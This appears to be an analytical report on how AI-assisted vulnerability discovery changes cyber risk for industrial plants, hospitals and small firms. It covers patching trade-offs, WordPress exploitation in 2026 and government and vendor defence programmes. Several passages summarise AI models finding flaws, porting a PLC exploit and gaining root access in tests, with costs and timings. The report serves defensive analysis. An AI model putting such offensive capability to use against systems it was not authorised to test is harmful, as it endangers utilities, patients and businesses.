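Counts of industrial devices reachable from the internet cover only some types of equipment. Forescout's *BRIDGE:BREAK* (2026) found thousands of serial-to-IP converters online, which utilities, manufacturers and healthcare organisations use to connect old machines to modern networks. It also found 22 new flaws in converters made by Lantronix and Silex. The exposed converters are far fewer than the 4.4 million PHP services that Modat counted, but a converter may connect a pump or a patient monitor to the network. The count does not show how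 many of the exposed converters have the new flaws or connect to anything important.

### Large utilities, small water systems and hospitals

A national grid operator can keep a spare controller for testing updates, pay people to watch its network at night and press its supplier for a fix, while a village water utility with one part-time technician can do none of this. A hospital usually has some technical staff, but it also has a wide variety of devices, many of which only the manufacturer may update. Taking a scanner out of service to patch it also means postponing patients' scans.

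Large utilities have long been worth attacking. *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* (Anthropic, 2026) says that state-sponsored groups have spent years gaining footholds in infrastructure so they can disrupt it. Those groups already employ skilled people, so AI probably changes the risk less for the utilities they target. It should change the risk more for small operators, if Meserole is right that many of them escaped attention because they were not worth a skilled attacker's effort.

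A successful attack on a small water system would affect far fewer people than one on a large utility, and the small system's staff may be able to run the pumps by hand for a few days. However, small systems often buy the same few controllers, so an attacker who has worked out how to disrupt one may be able to disrupt many. The main risk to small operators is therefore that someone repeats a low-effort attack across many of them. For large operators, the risk is a single successful attack by someone willing to spend a long time on it.

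### What AI found in embedded software

In November 2026 Forescout returned to the TCP/IP stacks to test whether generally available AI models could find flaws in them on a small budget. Its researchers built a tool around Anthropic's Claude models and ran it on ten stacks, seven of which people had already studied in the earlier project. Pogorelec (2026) reports the results in *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch*.

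| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Initial findings | 362 |
| Left after removing duplicates | 312 |
| Confirmed by testing and review | 99 |
| Of these, previously unknown | 66 |
| Of the unknown ones, rated high or critical | 52%, or about 34 |

The models cost about $1,200 to $2,300 to run, or $18 to $35 for each new flaw, excluding labour. The automated analysis took about 10 hours and the validation about 80. If people did all the validation at, say, $100 an hour, it would have cost $8,000, several times as much as running the models.

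Testing showed that 32% of the 312 suspected flaws were real, which is closer to curl's 24% than to the 94.2% that outside firms reported for Anthropic's scan. Forescout had a similar result earlier in the year with OpenNDS, a program that runs login pages on Wi-Fi routers and other network devices. An AI tool flagged 72 possible flaws, then dismissed 66 of them, and only two of the remaining six were real. Anyone can now produce a list of suspected flaws in industrial software cheaply, but finding out which ones matter still takes time and a working copy of the software.

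Geller (2026), in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, reports Forescout's estimate that work that took 90 hours with AI would have taken nine months without it. Nine months is roughly 1,500 working hours for one person, which would make the tool about 17 times faster. This probably overstates the gain. The nine-month figure comes from an earlier project, which covered 14 stacks. The 90 hours exclude the time spent building the tool, and the researchers used what they had learned in the earlier project to write its 32 scanning rules. An attacker without that experience would have needed longer. But the rules now exist, and applying them to another product should take little work.

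Specialists had already spent months on seven of these ten stacks, and the tool still found 66 new flaws across all ten. Pogorelec doesn't report how many of the 66 were in those seven, so some or even most of them could be in the three stacks that the earlier project left out. In the OpenNDS tests, though, one of the new flaws was in code that Forescout's own researchers had checked by hand.

The affected software runs in industrial equipment, medical devices and network hardware. Siemens has identified affected controllers in three of its product lines for building automation. Other manufacturers are still investigating, so nobody can yet tell how many hospitals or plants have a vulnerable device. Some of the devices are discontinued and have no supplier to write a patch. Owners who learn which components their devices contain can use the finding to decide what to isolate or replace, but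 for the rest, the research only increases the number of flaws that others know about.

### What it takes to reach physical equipment

Meserole told Congress in June that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved one of AISI's complex simulated attacks. His testimony does not mention industrial controls, so the result is evidence that the model can break into computers, not that it can operate a plant.

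*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes an AI agent that took over two simulated networks when nobody was defending them. One network represented a technology company with about 20 machines. Both were easier targets because they contained reused passwords and traces of earlier break-ins. A bank would be harder to attack, but a small water company might not be when its only technician is off duty.

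Anthropic reports that researchers at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, in far less time than a human expert would have needed. The purpose was defensive, and Anthropic calls the work a proof of concept. It suggests that AI can save experts time even when the target is an industrial plant, but it does not show that someone without their knowledge of water treatment could have done the same.

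An experiment on real equipment also shows the difficulty of using AI to attack industrial devices. Forescout's researchers asked Claude to adapt an existing exploit from one model of programmable logic controller (PLC) to another. PLCs are small computers that switch machinery on and off, and their users include water utilities (Jones, 2026, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*). The work took hours and cost hundreds of dollars, and the controller ended up unusable (Kovacs, 2026, *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*).

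A lack of engineering knowledge protects plants better against subtle sabotage than against crude disruption. An attacker who can't quietly control a pump may still be able to disable its controller, and a utility may need weeks to replace an old one. Such an attack is also inexpensive for a criminal group, though the group would need access to a similar device to practise on.

Attackers also have to reach the equipment. In a well-designed plant, the control network is separate from the office network and the internet, so someone who breaks into the email system still can't send commands to a turbine. Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence work, told a congressional hearing that the immediate risk from a flaw is lower if attackers can't reach it (Joyce, 2026, *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*).

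Separating the control network from the office network lowers the risk but does not fully cancel the effect of AI. As an invented example, suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into the office network, a 10% chance of crossing from there to the control network and a 20% chance of then doing serious physical damage. The overall chance is one in 500. If AI raises the first chance to 40%, the overall chance becomes one in 125, which is four times as high but still small for any one plant. If AI also doubles the other two chances, the overall chance is about one in 31. The increase in risk therefore depends on which steps AI makes easier. There is strong evidence that it makes breaking into ordinary computers easier, but little evidence for the later steps.

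Some equipment is not separated from the internet. In October 2026 attackers disrupted refrigeration systems in French supermarkets, which can spoil food and cause large financial losses. Zaltzman (2026) reports in *Firmware to Root in 30 Minutes* that they targeted systems made by the Danish company Danfoss, and treats the attacks as a warning about internet-facing equipment. Zaltzman works for Claroty, an industrial security company that had published flaws in Danfoss controllers earlier in the year. After the attacks, Claroty tested how quickly an AI agent could reproduce that research, and reports that the agent got from the firmware to root access in 30 minutes.

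Nobody has confirmed how the attackers got in. They may have used the flaws Claroty reported, a different flaw or a password that nobody had changed, so these facts don't establish that AI turned published flaws into an attack on shops. The case does show that attackers can cause physical losses without first going through an office network.

The same uncertainty applies to how often attacks on infrastructure depend on new flaws. A count of attacks in 2025 and 2026 that separated those using new flaws, known flaws and weak passwords would be a good test of the surplus view. Individual cases are a poor substitute because victims often do not publish how the attackers got in, and sometimes do not know.

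Testimony to Congress only partly shows how exposed critical infrastructure is. Joyce said that the intrusions Google investigates most often begin with an exploit, but those intrusions affect all kinds of organisation. Jack Cable, a former CISA official who now runs a company that secures AI-written code, testified alongside Joyce that attackers generally use kinds of flaw that have been known for decades. This doesn't support the surplus view, because a newly discovered flaw of a familiar kind is still a zero-day, and a plant can't patch it until somebody writes a fix. Cable argued that developers could prevent such flaws by writing software differently, which would help the next generation of controllers more than the ones already in service.

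### What a hasty patch can cost

Operators have good reason to be careful with updates. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers, and about 8.5 million computers crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

Microsoft estimated that the crash caused by CrowdStrike's update hit less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many of them ran essential services. According to CrowdStrike's review, the update was meant to gather information about possible new attack techniques. It did not fix a flaw, but a patch that suppliers and operators rush through testing can fail in the same way.

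CrowdStrike has far more technical staff than a water company, yet its own checks missed the mistake in its faulty 2024 update. This single failure cannot show how often updates cause outages, or whether AI discovery has made them more common.

The risk of outages from patching depends on the number of patches as well as their quality. Suppose one patch in 200 causes an outage at a plant. If the plant installs 20 patches a year, it can expect an outage about once a decade. If AI discovery raises that to 100 patches a year and the failure rate stays the same, it can expect one every two years. A dental practice loses a morning to an outage, but at a hospital or a power station an outage could do as much harm as the attack the patch was meant to prevent, and the patch is far more certain to arrive than the attack. It may therefore be right to leave a low-risk flaw open until the next shutdown,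 provided that attackers cannot reach the device.

### The help on offer

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced its Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which provides AI models, on-site engineers and threat research to companies that already protect infrastructure, rather than directly to utilities. The eleven founding partners include the consultancies Accenture and Deloitte, the industrial security companies Dragos and Nozomi Networks, and the equipment makers Hitachi and Rockwell Automation. *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the partners will look for flaws in their customers' systems and fix them.

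Working through these companies is sensible because operators already trust them near their equipment. But most of the partners are consultancies or security companies. They can find a flaw in another company's controller and help shield the device, but generally only the manufacturer can patch it. Hitachi and Rockwell can patch their own products, and a fix from either could protect every customer that installs it.

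Anthropic acknowledges that infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix", and that Project Glasswing has not yet reduced cyber risk enough. *Anthropic rolls out program for 'long-term commitment' to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the programme will begin with a small group of providers to learn what works. Sabin points out that Anthropic has not explained how partners will test and install fixes without disrupting utilities, or who will pay for the computing. The difficulty of installing fixes without disruption is the main reason plants patch slowly, so a programme that only finds more flaws would leave the hardest part undone. Who pays will probably decide whether small utilities benefit, since they are the least able to hire the partners.

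An earlier Anthropic programme, aimed more directly at small public bodies, offers up to $15 million in Claude credits to US state, local, tribal and territorial governments. Smaller governments can apply for up to $100,000 each, and there may be extra places for large local bodies such as power and water districts, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*. If every recipient took $100,000, the money would reach 150 of the tens of thousands of governments in the United States. Constantin reports that more than half of the states have received models and technical support. Those states may be able to pass that help on to their towns. But the credits pay for the use of Claude, and a small water district is more likely to lack a technician than access to a model.

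The US government has taken on the task of telling operators what to fix first. According to CSIS, the White House order of 2 June began to set out a role for the government as a clearinghouse that would rank flaws and share guidance. On 14 July the administration announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which uses models such as Mythos and is meant to send federal agencies and private companies "prioritized and actionable" information about threats and repairs (S&P Global, 2026).

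A national list of priority patches could be more useful to a small operator than access to an AI model. A plant that can install only a few patches a year needs to know which ones matter, and current severity ratings and lists of exploited vulnerabilities are a poor guide. But a national list can't account for how each plant's network is arranged, so somebody on site still has to check whether the plant has the affected device and whether attackers can reach it.

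CISA, the agency that normally advises infrastructure operators, may struggle to help them. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reported in April that the administration had cut CISA's funding and staff and proposed further cuts. By then, the nominee to run the agency had waited more than a year for Senate confirmation. The June order gives CISA more work, and with less money and fewer staff, it may not be able to get even good guidance to the operators who most need someone to explain it.

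The order also calls for a 30-day review of new frontier models before release, which CSIS supports. The review should let the government learn what a model can do before attackers have it. A month is enough time to issue a warning and perhaps to make an emergency fix to a browser, but not to patch systems in a plant that shuts down only once a year.

CSIS's own proposals address the shortage of money and people more directly. It wants Congress to fund security work at local utilities, small businesses and open-source projects, and to require or strongly encourage thorough checks of government and civilian networks. It also proposes a coalition of private companies that would provide free tools, funding and expertise to help secure old industrial control systems. Finally, it wants CISA to design a national system for tracking breaches, which a new research centre would later run. This system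 could provide the missing data on how attackers get into infrastructure if operators reported honestly.

Funding for utilities seems the most valuable of these, because it could pay for a spare controller to test patches on, a firewall or a second technician. CSIS's timetable is less convincing. It urges every organisation that uses business software to strengthen its defences, ideally within a few months, and hopes AI will then find and repair flaws almost continuously. It concedes that the best results so far come from controlled tests and pilot projects. Continuous repair suits a cloud service, but somebody still has to approve each change in a power station, and separation and monitoring are likely to protect it better than faster repair for years to come.

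Anthropic's disclosure policy makes an exception for software that is hard to update. Without it, a flaw in a turbine controller could become public long before any plant had shut down to install the patch. But while disclosure is delayed, operators who could have isolated the device may not hear about the flaw, and an attacker with a similar model may find it independently.

The exception also applies only to flaws that Anthropic reports. Other researchers and companies set their own deadlines, and attackers don't follow any. Because the exception depends on having a supplier to negotiate with, it offers little for the discontinued devices in Forescout's study. Researchers who find a flaw in one of these devices can either publish it, though nobody will patch it, or leave the owners unaware of it. Publishing does more good if the owners can identify their devices and cut them off from the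 network, which many cannot yet do.

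## How exposed small organisations are

Most small organisations don't run industrial equipment such as pumps or turbines. Attackers mostly want their money, and can reach them through a website, a mailbox or the device that lets staff connect from home. An organisation without security staff is unlikely to notice when somebody publishes a flaw in one of these, so its safety depends heavily on automatic updates and its suppliers.

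### How attackers get in now

Axios, citing Verizon, reported that at least one in five cyber incidents hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees, and that about a quarter of those involved a software vulnerability. Together, these figures imply that vulnerability-related incidents at small firms made up about 5% of all recorded incidents. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) attributes 7,256 of its roughly 31,900 incidents (23%) to firms of that size, and about 26% of small-firm breaches began with a vulnerability. Applying that breach rate to small-firm incidents gives about 6% of the total.

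Both results are minimums, because Verizon does not know the victim's size in about three quarters of incidents. Among victims whose size is known, 93% were small. If nearly all the rest were small too, and attackers used flaws against them equally often, the share would be about a quarter. The data also leave out attacks that nobody noticed or reported.

| How the breach began | Firms with fewer than 1,000 employees | All organisations |
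|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerability | 26% | 31% |
| Stolen or misused passwords | 13% | 13% |
| Phishing | 9% | 16% |

The three routes add up to less than half of small-firm breaches, and Verizon's summary does not break down the rest. Vulnerabilities are the largest known route, but their share is smaller at small firms than elsewhere. This is weak evidence against the idea that unpatched software was a special problem for small firms before Mythos Preview, because the figures count firms with 900 employees as small. Firms of that size may have a security team, so the figures may describe a dental practice poorly.

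Verizon also considers small organisations disproportionately affected by ransomware. About 96% of the ransomware victims of known size had fewer than 1,000 employees. But small firms also made up 93% of the known victims across all incidents, so the 96% shows that ransomware gangs attack small firms but is weak evidence that they prefer them. Many of these criminals attack many organisations in the hope that some will pay, and care little about the victim's industry or revenue. Among ransomware victims, 38% had passwords that criminals had already obtained, and 29% had unpatched flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, such as firewalls.

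### Why minor products become worth searching

Small firms often use software that few people outside their trade have heard of, such as a booking system for dentists or a plugin that adds wholesale prices to an online shop. Obscurity has given these products some protection, because a skilled person's time was better spent on Windows. Searching a product for flaws makes financial sense to a criminal only if

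installations × chance of finding a usable flaw × average profit per installation > cost of the search.

Suppose, for illustration, that a search has a one in ten chance of success and that each installation brings in $1 on average, because most victims yield nothing. If a specialist's search costs $5,000, a product needs more than 50,000 installations for the search to be profitable. If a model can do the same search for $50, the threshold falls to 500. CERT-EU estimates that each new generation of models has cut the cost of equivalent analysis roughly tenfold. At that rate, the cost would fall from $5,000 to $50 in two generations.

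Even if searching were free, however, attacking a small organisation would not be worthwhile if breaking in and collecting the money cost more than the victim would pay, as the surplus view would predict. The ransomware figures suggest that many small firms are already profitable to attack. For the others, the danger depends on how much of the work of breaking in and collecting the money AI can also do.

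### A flaw found in six hours

Finding a flaw also takes less skill than it used to. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter for the news site CyberScoop with no coding experience, describes using two free AI models to find, test and report a flaw in WPIDE, a plugin for managing a WordPress site's files. The work took six hours. More than 40,000 sites use the plugin, and an outside security company confirmed the flaw within 24 hours.

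The plugin's makers fixed the flaw fairly quickly. According to the technical account, *WPIDE ≤ 3.6.4* (Otto, 2026), he reported it on 30 October and they released a complete fix on 8 November. CyberScoop's summary calls it critical, but the flaw's severity score of 8.8 out of 10 makes it "high", one category lower. The flaw was left over from an incomplete repair of another flaw, published in July, so owners who had updated promptly over the summer were still vulnerable.

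One success does not show how often beginners succeed, and people who spend six hours and find nothing seldom write about it. An incomplete fix may also be easier to spot than a flaw in code that nobody has questioned. Otto doubts that this flaw will become the next PHP2Shell, but he infers that thousands of people must be discovering that they can do the same, and that some of them mean harm. The first inference seems right, because reports of flaws in many projects have multiplied this year, and the second is plausible.

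Otto reported the vulnerability he found, so a fix for the plugin was available before the public knew of the problem, but users still had to install it. An owner who updates plugins on the first of each month would have installed it on 1 December, 23 days after its release and eight days after CyberScoop published the technical details.

### Attacks on small websites in 2026

WordPress provides the best public evidence of what AI discovery means for small organisations, because it runs about 40% of all websites. Its plugins have long been its weakest part. The security company Patchstack counted 11,334 new flaws in WordPress and its add-ons in 2025 (McSaveney, 2026, *AI finds WordPress flaws faster, NZ sites must patch in hours*). Plugins accounted for 91% of them, while WordPress's own core code had only six.

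Researchers using AI then turned to the WordPress core. The WordPress bug bounty programme, which pays people who report flaws, had received dozens of reports a month for nine years, but received 450 in July 2026. Wrigley (2026) notes in *Rudy Faile on How WordPress Is Fighting Exploding AI-Driven Vulnerabilities* that this year's total already exceeds the previous 12 years combined. Between 17 July and 18 November, WordPress published eight security releases with 76 fixes to the core.

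The July release fixed two flaws known together as wp2shell. The security company Searchlight Cyber had used an OpenAI model to find a way to take over a site without logging in. McSaveney reports that this took about ten hours and cost roughly $25 by Patchstack's estimate, which presumably covers computing and not the researchers' salaries. Searchlight Cyber reported the problem privately, and WordPress released the patch on 17 July. By 21 July attackers were exploiting the flaws on a large scale (Constantin, 2026, *Hackers are mass-exploiting two WordPress vulnerabilities*).

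This case supports the late-patcher view better than the PHP emergency does. Researchers used AI to find the problem, handled it responsibly and got it fixed, and attackers then broke into sites whose owners had not updated. A count of those sites would show how much harm the attacks did.

WordPress patched a critical flaw on 22 September, and Patchstack recorded the first attempt to exploit it at 11:49 UTC the same day. By the next day, attack traffic had grown more than tenfold. *Critical WordPress Vulnerability Exploited Immediately After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) also reports that exploitation began within hours. WordPress core had never appeared on CISA's list of exploited flaws before 2026. *WordPress core on US exploited-flaws list four times in 2026* (McSaveney, 2026) reports that it had appeared four times by November.

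Attackers are also using flaws in much smaller products. In September they used a recently patched flaw in Wholesale Lead Capture, an add-on for online shops, to plant a hidden way back into the sites (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Third-party WooCommerce plugin hits WordPress sites with PHP backdoor*). That month attackers also used flaws in two other plugins, Elementor Pro and Super Forms, in more than 440,000 attacks. Together, those two plugins offered far more targets than the niche shop add-on (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Two major security flaws are affecting more than six million WordPress websites*), so criminals evidently find both large and small pools of targets worthwhile. They attacked obscure plugins before AI as well, so these two cases do not establish that AI caused the attacks by making flaws easier to find.

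### Two firms and five fixes

Two hypothetical firms each have 15 employees and nobody in charge of security. The first rents its email, accounts and online shop from large providers. Its shop runs on WordPress, but the host manages the software. The second runs its own WordPress site with several plugins, an office file server and a remote-access device that lets staff connect from home. A developer once switched off the site's automatic updates because one had broken the checkout page. A contractor now installs all updates on the first of each month, except on the remote-access device, which nobody has been asked to look after.

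The firms are invented, but the dates for the WordPress core and the plugin are real. Each delay is measured from the release of the fix.

| What needs fixing | Fix released | Delay at the renting firm | Delay at the self-managing firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPress core, July | 17 July | None; the host acted before the release | 15 days |
| WordPress core, September | 22 September | Hours, if the host updates the same day | 9 days |
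| WPIDE plugin | 8 November | Does not use it | 23 days |
| File server | Monthly | Has none | Up to a month |
| Remote-access device | Irregular | Has none | 43 days or more |

The first entry for the renting firm is based on a real case. Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, said it had protected every site it hosts before the July release, according to Сизов (2026), in *Хакери використовують помилки WordPress, ставлячи під загрозу мільйони вебсайтів*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. The 43 days are the median time organisations took to fully fix flaws on CISA's exploited list in Verizon's data for 2025, up from 32 days a year earlier. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws during the year, so a device that nobody looks after could easily stay vulnerable for much longer.

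The self-managing firm was therefore open to attack for 15 days in July and August, and criminals were breaking into similar sites for most of that time. The contractor's monthly maintenance was not unusual, and it was a reasonable plan when WordPress had six core flaws in a year. It costs little more now, because the contractor can install several releases in one visit, but the firm is at greater risk in the days between visits.

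The renting firm no longer has to fix most software flaws, but it is still at risk. It still has to restart its browsers and laptops so that updates take effect, and decide who can log in to what. Passwords also matter more, because all its data sits behind login pages that anyone on the internet can reach. One stolen password could expose its accounts or its customers.

The other firm could shorten its exposure without moving anything by turning automatic updates back on, which would probably cut the two WordPress core delays to a day or so. Replacing the file server with rented storage would remove another row from the table. The remote-access device is the hardest to deal with, since somebody has to know it exists, watch for the manufacturer's notices and install the fix when nobody is working from home.

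### Relying on one supplier

A firm that rents everything is also exposed to its providers' mistakes. Verizon found third-party involvement in 55% of small-firm breaches, compared with 48% of all breaches. It links the overall rise in third-party involvement to organisations' reliance on others for software as well as services, so the 55% does not measure the risk of renting. That figure might also include breaches through flaws in remote-access devices at firms that manage their own systems.

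Suppliers can be slow to fix basic problems. Among those whose cloud accounts had missing or badly configured second login factors, only 23% had fully fixed the problem. Suppliers took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and badly set permissions. A large email provider probably does better than these suppliers, but a small customer has no practical way to check.

For a single firm, renting from a careful provider is likely to be safer on average, but one breach at the provider can harm many customers at once. If 10,000 firms run their own systems and each has a 5% chance of a breach in a given year, about 500 have one every year. If they all move to a single provider with a 1% yearly chance of a breach that exposes everybody, the average falls to 100 a year, but all 10,000 are exposed together about once in 100 years. There would not be enough consultants to help them all,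 and insurers would face every claim in the same month. This happened on a smaller scale when affiliates of ShinyHunters took data about some 200 customers from one software supplier.

An outage can cause the same pattern of losses without an attacker. A firm that rents its email, accounting software and online shop from one company could lose all three at once. Using two providers limits the loss but gives the firm two sets of logins to protect. For a firm of 15 people, keeping its own copy of its customer list and financial records is probably a better use of effort.

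### Evidence for automatic updates

Automatic updates have the best evidence of any measure for small organisations, although that evidence is thin. WordPress installs minor security releases by default, and in July it forced the update wherever it could. Five days after the release, the security consultant Daniel Card looked at about 3,500 WordPress sites and estimated that fewer than 15% were vulnerable. Сизов applies this estimate to about 90 million sites worldwide, which is doubtful because the sites Card chose may not resemble the rest.

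Some of the other 85% or more were never vulnerable, because the July flaws affected only recent versions of WordPress and these sites ran older ones. But if most sites had begun with a vulnerable version, ordinary manual patching would not have brought the vulnerable share so low in five days. A count of the same sites on 16 July would have shown how much the forced update achieved.

Many business sites have automatic updates switched off. McSaveney says this is usually because a developer feared breaking a custom feature, the host disabled the updates, or a maintenance plan installs them all on a set day. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many sites have them off. About 35% of WordPress sites run version 6 or older, but that does not show how many have disabled updates, because WordPress sends security fixes to versions as old as 4.7.

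A web host can update its customers' sites for them, with mixed results. The Japanese company Xserver updated affected customers' sites around 31 July, announced it on 24 August and emailed them the next day, according to 山本 (2026), in *エックスサーバー、wp2shell対応で顧客のWordPressを更新*. Owners who would never have updated were much better off. But customers waited two weeks for the update, only a day less than the imaginary firm with its monthly contractor, and attackers had been exploiting the flaws for at least ten of those days.

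Automatic updates also cannot help when the maker has abandoned a product. WPVulnerability's *How dangerous are WordPress vulnerabilities?* (2026) includes flaws that will never get a fix, and the owner then has to remove the plugin. The update system can have flaws too. McSaveney notes that WordPress repaired one on 28 October and that CISA added it to the exploited list six days later. An update can also break a site, as the developer in the example had found, but a shop whose checkout fails for a morning usually loses less than one that criminals have taken over.

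### Paying someone to watch

A managed security provider looks after a customer's defences for a fee. It can apply virtual patches, which are rules that block known attacks on a flaw before they reach the vulnerable software. CERT-EU says shared services of this kind can apply such rules within hours, whereas installing the real patch might take weeks. In July, Cloudflare used such rules to block attacks on vulnerable WordPress sites.

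The speed is well documented, but the effect on breaches is not. A fair test would compare similar small firms with and without a provider, and the companies that sell these services have little reason to fund such a test. A virtual patch protects only the traffic that passes through the provider, so it would not protect the remote-access device in the example if staff connected to it directly. Still, for a firm with nobody to read security notices, a provider that acts within hours could remove most of the delay shown in the table.

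### Passwords, backups and insurance

A second login factor, such as a code from a phone, makes a stolen password much less useful. In Verizon's figures for small firms, about 22% of breaches began with passwords or phishing, which is roughly the most that second factors could have prevented. Second factors would not have stopped the 26% that began with a vulnerability. For the renting firm they are probably the most valuable measure, since its login pages are its main weak point. The published figures on missing second factors cover suppliers, so they do not show how many small firms use second factors.

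Backups limit the damage after every other measure has failed. Verizon found that 69% of ransomware victims did not pay, and that the median payment among those who did fell from $150,000 to $139,875. Good backups could explain part of this, but so could better advice from the police or demands that victims could not afford. The figures cover organisations of every size and do not show which had working backups. Backups also cannot undo the theft of data, which criminals may threaten to publish.

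Several governments offer free advice, and some will scan an organisation's internet-facing systems for known flaws. A scan could reveal that a device forgotten by a firm that manages its own IT is visible to anyone on the internet, but the firm would still need somebody to fix the problem. There is little public evidence on how many small firms use these services, or whether those that do have fewer breaches than similar firms that don't. Cuts at CISA make the US services less likely to grow to meet the need. The coalition of companies that CSIS proposes for old industrial systems would also help small businesses.

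Insurance can pay for recovery, and an insurer can require backups or second login factors before it sells a policy. It is hard to tell whether this prevents breaches, because firms that buy insurance may already be more careful. Insurers are well placed to find out because they know which measures each customer reported and which customers later made a claim. Brokers and reinsurers already contribute cases to Verizon's study. Published claim rates for small firms with and without automatic updates would be better evidence than another survey of what firms say they do.

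### What suppliers must do by law

All of these measures leave the work to the customer or somebody the customer pays. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts more of it on the companies that sell software and connected devices. Suppliers have had to report certain vulnerabilities and incidents since September 2026 and must comply fully by December 2027, according to CERT-EU. From then on, manufacturers must provide security updates for a support period, normally at least five years. Where it suits the product, those updates must install automatically unless the user opts out.

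This should help a firm that manages its own systems more than one that rents them. The self-managing firm cannot judge whether a remote-access device is secure, and a legal minimum means it doesn't have to. Default update settings may matter most, since they protect owners who never read notices. CERT-EU expects the Act to push suppliers to find flaws before release, which AI is making cheaper.

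The reporting duty is too recent to have shown any effect on breaches, and the Act's other duties have not begun. Apart from reporting, the Act generally does not apply to products that were on the market before December 2027 unless the maker substantially changes them, so the devices now in small offices will mostly stay outside it. Software that volunteers give away outside any business is also largely exempt, and this probably includes many free plugins. A very small company that sells a plugin may decide that compliance costs too much and withdraw it, leaving its users to find a replacement or keep running the last version.

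Five years is also short compared with how long small firms keep equipment. A router that a dental practice buys in 2028 could stop receiving updates in 2033 and, if it lasts as long as the twelve-year-old routers in use today, stay connected until 2040.
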